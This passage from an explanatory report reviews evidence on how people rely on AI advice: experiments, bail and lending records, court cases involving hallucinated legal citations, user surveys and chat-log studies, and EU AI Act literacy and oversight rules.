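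About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation put 60% of the money in risky products and the other 20%, the risky share of the final portfolios would differ by about 15 percentage points. Most participants (81%) revised their choice, and they moved about halfway towards the advice on average. A short rationale made no detectable difference. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on return relative to risk.

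For these users, knowing that another model could give very different advice may matter more than knowing how often the AI is wrong. They could see this immediately by asking a second model. Neither experiment included planted errors or varied how confident the chatbot sounded, so they don't show whether investors would notice errors or differences in confidence.

Users can also test whether advice is stable without knowing whether it is right. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examined how AI investment advice changes when the same person answers a question about risk tolerance differently on another day. Such answers vary even when a person's circumstances don't, so one person can receive very different recommendations. An investor could ask for advice again, giving a slightly more cautious answer about risk, and see how much the recommended portfolio changes. A large change would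 be a reason to get other advice, although stable advice could still be bad.

### What professional knowledge adds

The table shows who took part in these experiments, how soon someone in the same position could check the AI, and whether the researchers compared reactions to better and worse advice.

| Experiment | Participants | When a user could check | Compared better and worse advice |
|---|---|---|---|
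| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 law students | At once, for citations | No |
| Revision trial described by Minnesota Law | About 100 law students | At once, against the legal materials | No |
| Schneiders and colleagues | 288 lay people | At once, for names of laws | No |
| Green and Chen | 1,156 and 732 online workers | After months or years | Yes |
| Commerford and colleagues | 170 auditors | Perhaps never | No |
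| Takayanagi and colleagues | 60 people at a university | At once, for recorded preferences | Yes, indirectly |
| Choi, Kim and colleagues | 400 employees with pensions | After years, for returns | No |

The auditors were the only professionals in the table who worked on a task from their own field, and their results concern how much AI evidence they accepted. In another experiment, described by the Wisconsin School of Business, 115 financial executives assessed the value of a patent. Executives whose own company used AI recorded larger corrections in response to an audit. Familiarity with AI may have made them more willing to accept a correction, but the result doesn't show that they could recognise a bad one.

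These experiments therefore give some evidence that professionals' acceptance of AI advice depends on its source, but almost none on whether professional knowledge helps people tell right advice from wrong. Law students are a reasonable substitute for junior lawyers on a research task, but they have little experience of how a judge or an opposing lawyer will attack a weak argument. Online workers are a poorer substitute for loan officers, who may have information about an applicant that the algorithm lacks. To measure how well professionals tell right advice from wrong, researchers would have to give practising lawyers or loan officers a mix of both, as the trials with physicians and radiologists did.

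## Records from courts and lenders where AI advice is in use

Judges and loan officers make real decisions with advice from an algorithm, so their records might show whether professionals know when to overrule it. But the records are always incomplete, because nobody sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, or how a defendant who was required to post bail would have behaved if released without it. Counting only the visible mistakes therefore makes strict decision-makers look better than they are, because a lender who refuses nearly everyone has almost no defaults.

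### Judges with and without a risk score

An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided part of this problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests in which a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment used each person's age and criminal history to rate their risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula, much simpler than a language model, turned the ratings into a recommendation. The researchers decided at random whether the judge saw it.

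They counted two kinds of error. One was giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, which is visible. The other was setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, which isn't. However, random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike, so about the same share of people in each would have behaved well on a signature bond. This gives

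change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct signature bonds)

Suppose in every 100 cases without the recommendation, 60 people get a signature bond and behave well, and 15 get one and misbehave. With the recommendation, the numbers are 61 and 13. The judge makes two fewer bad releases and sets unnecessary bail in one fewer case, for a total of three fewer errors. The researchers can work this out without knowing how many people got unnecessary bail in total.

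The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation, whether or not the judge saw it.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Judge didn't see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Agreement rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, but the error rates didn't change significantly. Judges followed the advice somewhat more often without becoming more accurate.

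Comparing judges with the algorithm alone is harder, because the algorithm never decided a case by itself. Only the cases where the two disagreed matter for this comparison. In 20.7% of cases, the judge chose a signature bond and the algorithm recommended bail, and the outcome is known. In another 9.4%, the judge chose bail and the algorithm recommended a signature bond. The researchers had to consider every possible outcome for these cases, which gives a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose that 10% of the defendants in the first group went on to commit a violent crime. Out of every 100 cases, the judge was then right in 18.6 and the algorithm in 2.1. Even if the algorithm was right in all 9.4 cases with an unknown outcome, it would still make about seven more errors per 100 cases than the judge.

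The judges also did better than the algorithm when compared on actual results. The algorithm alone would have set unnecessary bail more often, and for violent crime it would have made significantly more errors overall. Llama 3, a now outdated language model, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same information.

The judges may have done better than the algorithm mainly because they were more lenient, not because they knew which recommendations were wrong. Violent crime followed only about 5% of the arrests, so a judge who gave everyone a signature bond would probably have made few errors by this measure. The comparison also treats unnecessary bail as equally bad as a release followed by a violent crime. The judges were clearly better only if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad, so for someone who thinks the crime is ten times worse, the data don't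 show whether the judges or the algorithm did better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a simple rule for when to show judges the recommendation. Their best rule was to show it only when the score flagged a risk of violence and the other two ratings were fairly high. Compared with never showing it, this would lower the error rate for new crimes by about one percentage point. Knowing when to use this algorithm would therefore help only a little, at least on these interim data, which cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

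Dane County doesn't seem unusual. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Departures that aren't mistakes

Some judges overrule an algorithm because they care about something other than the outcome it predicts. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically departed from the associated recommendations. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

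Age explains part of this. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, who are at high risk of reoffending. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think teenagers are less to blame than older people. If researchers scored a lenient sentence only by whether the defendant reoffended, they would count it as underreliance on the algorithm. Teaching the judge more about the algorithm's errors wouldn't change the decision, because the judge already accepts the prediction.

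### What lenders add to a credit model

Lenders' goals are closer to what their models predict, so it is easier to tell whether lenders add information when they change a model's score. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with a credit-scoring company whose clients used its model to make monthly credit decisions. The company added a slider that let lenders adjust the model's score, and the researchers randomly chose half of the lenders to get it.

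According to the summary in *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021), when lenders with the slider departed from the model's recommended credit limits, late payments fell more afterwards and customers placed bigger orders. Cutting everyone's credit could also reduce late payments, but it would probably reduce orders too, so the combination suggests that lenders used knowledge the model lacked to move credit towards customers who deserved it. However, lenders chose whose limits to adjust, so these outcomes are weaker evidence than results from randomly assigning the slider.

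In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, which is hard to put into a database, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the business. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

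People don't necessarily add more in harder cases. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, describes a randomised experiment in car lending that compared an algorithm with human underwriters, who decide whether to grant loans and on what terms. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on riskier and more complex ones. A lender can also lower its default rate by refusing more people, but the higher profits make that explanation less likely here.

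A loan officer deciding whether to overrule a model should therefore ask whether they have relevant information the model lacks, rather than whether the case is hard. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports that loan officers in a field experiment made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Disagreeing at random with a good model would have made their decisions worse, so these officers probably had useful information that they would otherwise have ignored.

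### Court decisions about invented material

Anyone can look up a case that a lawyer cites, so legal citations don't have the missing-outcome problem. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and it leaves out hallucinations that no court discussed.

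The database had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), an estimated 712 that December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

The total is still growing, but new cases seem to be getting rarer. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The decline may shrink as older cases come to light. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026. It had only about 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then.

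Most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, analysed the database in October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries. Self-represented people were involved in 885 (59%) and lawyers in 587 (39%). The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classified 64% of a separate collection of confirmed and suspected cases as involving self-represented people and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee cautions that these figures don't show which group makes more errors, since nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files.

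### A brief with real cases and false quotations

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit describes how Steven Howe, a lawyer with a 40-year career and no disciplinary record, came to file a document containing AI errors. Howe represented a man who was appealing his prison sentence. A member of his staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, to create a first draft. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and then filed it. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

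The brief cited real legal sources, but three of its quotations didn't exist. It also misdescribed two earlier cases. For example, it said the court had reversed a longer sentence for a defendant's role in a crime, when the court had upheld it.

Howe told the court that he was "not familiar" with CoCounsel and hadn't used it in this way for an appeal before. He admitted that he hadn't adequately checked the draft. He seems to have had no clear idea where the tool might fail, rather than a firm belief that it was reliable, and that uncertainty was itself a reason to check. Searching the three sources for the quotations would have added a few minutes to six hours of work.

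The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred his conduct for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs. Huang and colleagues modelled this kind of situation, in which the person who decides how much to check bears only part of the consequences of an error.

A lawyer's account of what they believed isn't always reliable, because admitting carelessness can hurt the lawyer. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit considered a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer first blamed publicly available versions of the cases and didn't admit to using AI until the court asked directly. The court didn't believe her claim that she had used it only to organise and shorten her arguments.

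### Test results and filed errors

In tests, AI legal research tools have made errors much more often than most lawyers would accept. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that retrieve legal sources before answering. The tests date from 2024, so current tools probably hallucinate less often.

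They also describe the tools' answers, not the documents lawyers file. Lawyers who check the answers can remove errors, so court filings can contain few errors even when a tool makes many. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, law students who used such a tool left very few errors in their finished work.

Even a much lower error rate would justify a quick check. In the earlier example, a citation error took ten hours to fix. If 17% of answers contain such an error, the expected loss is about 100 minutes per answer. If newer tools make a tenth as many errors, the expected loss is still about ten minutes, which is longer than it usually takes to find a quotation in a case.

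### Why the count can't give an error rate

The number of cases in the database depends on several things besides how often AI makes mistakes:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an error the filer misses × share of those errors that someone notices × share of those that end up in the database

The number of recorded cases can more than double even when the error rate halves. Suppose people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, and 1% contain an error the filer missed. If someone notices the error in half of these documents, and half of the noticed cases reach the database, there are 250 recorded cases. The next year, people file 300,000 such documents, and only 0.5% contain a missed error. If people notice 70% of these, and 60% of the noticed cases reach the database, there are 630 recorded cases.

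All of these factors have probably changed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Publicity has given judges and opposing lawyers more reason to look for invented cases. Charlotin also finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and covers the US better because court information is more accessible there.

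A falling count is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that AI makes fewer errors, as Charlotin believes, or that people notice fewer of them. Elrod writes that hallucinations are now often false quotations or statements attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. Both explanations could be partly true if better models make fewer but subtler errors.

Scientific papers allow a better estimate because researchers can check every reference, whether or not anyone has complained. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, which conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. That is 0.13% of all the references audited, but the share for 2025 must be higher because many of the references were in older papers. Even the 2025 share wouldn't measure how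 often AI invents a citation, because it includes references that AI didn't produce. We could learn much more about lawyers from a similar audit of a random sample of court filings than from the database.

### A warning almost every lawyer has heard

Invented citations have been notorious since *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions from ChatGPT. When the court and the opposing side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also produced. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers kept filing invented citations despite court orders, ethics opinions and courses. Willison (2025) recalls in *AI Hallucination Cases* expecting the publicity to keep many professionals from making the same mistake.

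The database shows that a warning can be well known and easy to act on and still not prevent every error. It can't show that the warnings failed in general, because lawyers who heeded them and removed the false citations don't appear in it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who headed an AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy, where over 200 staff had received training. After learning that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He presumably knew that AI can be wrong, but he didn't check the cases properly.

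Other people may not think of the warning about chatbots because they don't realise they are using AI when its answer appears among ordinary search results. A Guardian report, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), describes a senior British prosecutor who cited an invented case. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

The warning that "AI makes up cases" is also less useful than it was. Checking that each case exists would have revealed nothing wrong with the cases in Howe's brief. A warning only about ChatGPT would be too narrow. Vaquill AI found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of these name a product sold to lawyers.

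A better rule is to open every case and find the passage you are relying on, because this works for any AI tool and doesn't require knowing where the tool fails. Hicks describes free tools for checking AI's work against court records, so people without a lawyer can follow the rule too. They can confirm that a case and a quotation are real, but may still find it hard to tell whether the case supports their argument.

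## Surveys, interviews and usage logs

Court records cover only the mistakes that someone noticed. Surveys can reach people whose mistakes nobody caught, and usage logs show what people typed to a chatbot. But neither usually records whether the AI's answer was right, so they can show how often people check answers but seldom whether people accept the right ones.

### What workers say about checking

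*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran the survey with partial funding from the consulting firm KPMG. Only 39% of respondents had any AI training, formal or informal, but 55% said they could evaluate the accuracy of AI responses.

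Among employees who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Both figures include people who said they had done so only rarely.

| At work, how often have you... | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |

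In answer to another question, 56% said they verified the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always, and only 4% said they never did. This is compatible with the 66%, because someone who checks nine answers out of ten belongs to both groups. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% of them must belong to both.

The 66% figure therefore isn't a rate of overreliance. Accepting an answer without checking it is sensible when the expected harm from an error is smaller than the effort of checking, and the survey didn't record what was at stake. A mistake doesn't prove poor judgement either. If every employee had accepted 27 answers, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, about 56% would have accepted at least one wrong answer.

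Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%), even after the researchers accounted for how often employees used AI. They were also more likely to say they regularly engaged critically with AI (53% compared with 40%). Training may make people more aware of their lapses, or employers may train the people who use AI for the widest range of tasks. The measure of complacent use also includes uploading company information to public tools, which has little to do with accepting wrong answers.

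Employees' trust in AI at work fell between 2022 and 2024 in 10 of the 17 countries with data for both years. In Brazil, the share willing to trust it fell from 77% to 56%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had encountered errors and made a "healthy recalibration" of their expectations. That is plausible, but a fall in general trust could also mean that people had become warier of right and wrong answers alike.

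In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 36% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February said they interacted with AI at least several times a day. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from the following month, found that Americans were using AI more but that their trust in it remained low.

Low trust in AI companies doesn't necessarily make people check a chatbot's answers. Good Morning America reports a CNN poll in which 69% of Americans trusted companies developing AI only "a little" or "not at all". But someone can distrust a company's motives and still accept its chatbot's answer about a tax deduction. In the Melbourne survey, too, people were more sceptical of AI's safety and effect on society than of its technical ability. The newer results update the findings on use and trust, but not the Melbourne figures on checking,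 which are almost two years old.

### What people believe a chatbot does

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI chatbot does when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the data.

| Belief | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses the next words from patterns it has learned | 28% |
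| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the next-word answer and 44% the database. About half of the public (51%) knew that AI can make things up, with little difference between users (49%) and non-users (52%). This question seems to have partly tested whether people knew the term "hallucination", because 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Some of them may have known that chatbots invent facts without knowing the word for it.

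The article suggests that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database may trust them too much, because they think they are getting verified facts. The survey didn't measure reliance, so this is a guess. The belief is also partly true of chatbots that search the web before answering.

DIGIT reports that some participants in a 2026 interview study by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, treated chatbots more like people, often without realising it. Some asked AI for advice on breaking up with a partner or used it for company while working from home. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a person might be more inclined to judge its reliability by how hard a question feels.

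Some people may not realise they are using AI. Pew Research Center asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and only 3% search engines. This is weak evidence, because people can know that search engines use AI and still think of something else first, but it is consistent with the earlier case of the British prosecutor apparently misled by an AI answer in search results.

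Research on these beliefs is hard to combine because studies define and measure mental models differently. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an LMU Munich review of 88 studies, calls the concept fragmented and the methods diverse. Gero and colleagues, as described by Rismani and colleagues, studied people playing a game with an AI and divided mental models into beliefs about its overall behaviour, its knowledge of different topics, and its behaviour on a single output. Survey questions about databases and next words cover how a system works in general, but a user deciding whether to accept an answer about a fever needs beliefs about the topic and the particular answer.

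Some evidence suggests that understanding a machine helps people supervise it. Rismani and colleagues cite research showing that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding unsafe behaviour than those who know only how to operate it. Those drivers may be able to predict the situations the system can't handle. As described earlier, learning how a writing assistant worked brought no such benefit, although people who learned this found the assistant easier to use.

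A 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues is more directly relevant to AI advice. It had 100 participants and found that learning was an important step towards appropriate reliance, according to *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025). None of this evidence links a belief such as "it looks answers up" or "it predicts the next word" to better reliance.

### Students who ignored right answers

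Zheng and colleagues studied what students did with real answers from a chatbot. In autumn 2023, students in a university study programme worked on quiz problems in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and economics. For the first 30 minutes of some sessions, the researchers replaced the students' human peers with ChatGPT-4. They analysed 315 conversations, each about one problem, with 182 students.

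For each conversation, they asked whether ChatGPT's advice was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. This method doesn't require a first answer from the student. The table shows the number of conversations with each outcome.

| ChatGPT's advice | Followed, final answer right | Followed, final answer wrong | Not followed, final answer right | Not followed, final answer wrong |
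|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

Students got a problem wrong 46 times after ignoring correct, relevant advice and 13 times after following wrong advice. Zheng and colleagues conclude that students didn't rely on AI too much.

ChatGPT gave correct, relevant advice 212 times and wrong advice 56 times, so students had far more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. They ignored 38% of the correct, relevant advice and followed 54% of the wrong advice. Relative to the number of chances for each, overreliance was more common than underreliance.

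The more serious problem was that students barely distinguished correct advice from wrong advice. They followed 62% of the correct, relevant advice and 54% of the wrong advice (a d′ of about 0.21), a gap small enough to have arisen by chance.

Errors in the labels may have made students look less discerning than they were. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, labelled whether the advice was correct and relevant and whether the student had followed it. Its labels matched those of human experts more than 85% of the time, but the researchers tested this on fewer than 30 conversations. Students who followed wrong advice got the right final answer more often (17 of 30) than those who followed correct, relevant advice (65 of 131), which suggests that the labels were imperfect or that much of the advice covered only part of a problem.

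In the largest group, students followed correct advice and still got the problem wrong. One student asked ChatGPT for the formula relating heat to entropy and got the right one, but then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because they hadn't converted the temperature from Celsius to kelvin. Knowing more about ChatGPT's errors wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

Some of ChatGPT's errors were easy to notice. In one conversation it gave two different answers to the same calculation, −617.00 and −618.67. A student could see that at least one was wrong without knowing anything about the subject, and a calculator would have shown which.

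The study's early date limits what it can show about students today. Many of the participants were unfamiliar with ChatGPT, and they had spent the previous eight weeks working with human peers, whom they may have trusted more. Current models make far fewer errors in calculations like these, so when a student follows most of a chatbot's advice today, that advice will usually be correct, even if the student is no better at recognising wrong advice.

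### Checks that a chat log misses

AI developers have much larger collections of conversations. In *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used its Claude models to look for 11 kinds of behaviour, such as checking facts, in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. About 12% of the conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document or code. The table shows how these differed from the rest.

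| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 points |

Users gave more instructions but questioned the results less, possibly because polished work looks finished. But Anthropic acknowledges that users may check such work outside the chat, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Running code is often a better check than asking Claude whether it is right, so users who question Claude less could even be checking their code more effectively.

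Users refined or built on earlier replies in 85.7% of the conversations. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it excluded anyone who asked one question, accepted the answer and left. The figure is therefore weak evidence that people rarely accept a first answer. Users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning, but longer conversations offer more chances to do so.

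Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see and use Claude. It advises users to continue the conversation with follow-up questions, which may improve their results but would also increase their use of its product. The company does report results unflattering to its users and lists most of these limitations itself.

Anthropic interviewed 129 people who had registered for its courses to learn how they check Claude's output outside the chat. *How people check Claude's work* reports that 51% described comparing the output with something external, such as source documents, tests, another person or another AI. A second AI isn't always an independent check, though, as the teams in the trivia tournaments found.

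Participants most often named lack of expertise as the obstacle to checking answers, although the interviewers had expected the main obstacle to be lack of time. Some people without a technical background, for instance, couldn't tell good code from bad. In a short questionnaire, participants were more confident about knowing when to verify an answer (3.9 out of 5) than about judging whether it was correct (3.7) or complete (3.5). These differences are small, but they fit the experiments in which people doubted an answer but had no better one.

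Eighteen people described an error they had missed, and half of them said it had changed how they worked. Some began asking Claude to quote its sources before making a recommendation, or approving each step of a long task separately, rather than simply resolving to be more careful. These habits don't require a user to know where Claude fails. But the participants were volunteers, mostly experienced users, and they were describing their own behaviour to an interviewer powered by Claude.

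Experience seems to help in other ways. In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get successful responses. They may have learned to write better prompts or to avoid tasks that Claude does badly, which would be a sign of a better mental model. Or people may have kept using Claude because it worked well for them. A successful response also doesn't show that the user relied on Claude appropriately.

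### Stated caution and observed behaviour

In surveys, people sound more careful about checking AI output than they are in experiments. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees said they usually or always verified AI output. In the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, 61% of participants never opened a source link, even though half of the answers were wrong.

This comparison doesn't prove that the employees exaggerated. They were describing their own work, where a mistake could embarrass them, while the participants were answering factual questions for a study. Some employees may also have used "verify" to mean rereading an answer to see whether it sounded right, which would catch few fluently worded errors. Even among the experienced Claude users, only about half described an external check.

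The sources also record different things.

| Source | What it records | Checks outside the chat | Whether the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | What employees remember and admit | Included if people report them | Unknown |
| Anthropic, conversation logs | What users typed | Missing | Unknown |
| Anthropic, interviews | Users' accounts of recent work | Included if people mention them | Known only if the user found out |
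| Zheng and colleagues | Conversations and final answers | Missing | Judged by GPT-4o |

A study could combine these methods by following the same people over several weeks. With their permission, researchers could collect a random sample of the chatbot answers they received, have experts judge the answers, and ask the users soon afterwards which ones they had checked and how. The researchers could then compare how cautious each person said they were with what that person did when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

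## AI literacy mandates and evidence on their effects

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations that develop AI systems (providers) or use them in their work (deployers) to address their staff's knowledge of AI. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) quotes the original wording, which required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who used AI on their behalf.

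The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this wording on July 27, 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, which requires employers to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result. The regulation's preamble explains that strict obligations didn't suit every kind of organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller companies.

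The change may matter less in practice than the wording suggests. The original duty already required only that organisations make their best efforts, and the European Commission's official guidance, *AI Literacy*, said that employers didn't have to measure what their employees knew. The change mainly removes the goal of a "sufficient" level of AI literacy, which the law never defined.

Both versions define AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Someone could meet this definition and still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Article 4 also does little for people who use AI for their own purposes, such as the traveller with a fever, because they aren't using it on an organisation's behalf.

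### Enforcement and official guidance

According to the Commission's guidance, national authorities were due to start enforcing Article 4 on August 2, 2026, six days after the new wording took effect. On that timetable, the earlier, stricter wording applied for almost 18 months without any national authority supervising it, so any effect it had in that period occurred with little threat of enforcement.

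Each country sets its own penalties, which can include warnings and fines. The European Commission says a penalty is more likely if poor training or guidance led to an incident. People who suffer harm may also be able to sue under national law. The amendment gave the EU's AI Office power over some companies, mainly those that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model. The office can fine these companies for breaking any provision of the Act. A hospital that buys a chatbot from such a company still answers to its national authority.

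The Commission's guidance leaves organisations a lot of freedom. At a minimum, staff should understand in general terms what AI is, how it works, which systems their organisation uses, and what the opportunities and dangers are. Employers should also consider the risks of each system and how much their staff already know. For example, if employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements, the Commission says the company should tell them about specific risks such as hallucination, though on its own this is only a general warning.

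*AI literacy*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, recommends recording what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part. It also recommends evaluating whether the measures met their objectives, but organisations choose those objectives themselves. A company could show everyone a short video about AI inventing facts and give an inspector a record of who watched it, but that record wouldn't show whether anyone now checks the answers that need checking.

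### A separate duty on automation bias

The AI Act has more specific rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias, defined as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it.

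The amendment postponed these requirements until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that fall under certain EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. This matters because providers control only some of the causes. For example, a software company can design the display, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. Another article of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the amendment postponed that duty too.

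Making overseers aware of automation bias also amounts to giving them a general warning, and it has the same weakness. The requirement that they understand a system's limitations could help more, if providers give them usable rules for when the system is likely to fail.

For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, the Act also requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses that they must do so independently, so one can't simply countersign the other's decision. This resembles the procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated, in which a second person judged disputed cases without seeing the AI's advice. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement.

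### Duties for lawyers and lessons for schools

Some rules for lawyers focus on checking AI's output. In 2023, the US federal judge Brantley Starr ordered lawyers in his court to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against traditional legal sources. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that lawyers also need a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the tools they use, and that how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task.

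A court can look up a citation to test whether a lawyer checked it, but it has no comparable test for whether a lawyer's understanding is "sufficient". Lawyers have kept filing invented citations despite such duties, but as with the warnings discussed earlier, this doesn't show that the duties failed.

China's education ministry told primary and secondary schools in May 2025 to teach AI in progressive stages, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026). Cities began making the courses compulsory that autumn, and Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million pupils. A ten-year-old in these classes may not use AI at work for another decade. By then, most rules about how current systems fail will be useless, but lessons on how to check a claim should stay useful for longer.

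Other governments rely more on encouragement. Britain offers free courses, with a digital badge for those who complete them, and aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. A US executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, but doesn't require employers to take part.

| Rule | Who must act | What an outsider can easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 of the AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI | Records of training and other measures |
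| Article 14 of the AI Act | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | The system's design and instructions |
| Judge Starr's order | Lawyers in one court | The certificate and the citations |
| China's school requirement | Schools | Whether pupils had the lessons |

### Training delivered

A literacy mandate could succeed at each of four steps: employers provide training, employees learn something from it, they change how they use AI, and they make fewer serious errors. Most of the data concern the first step.

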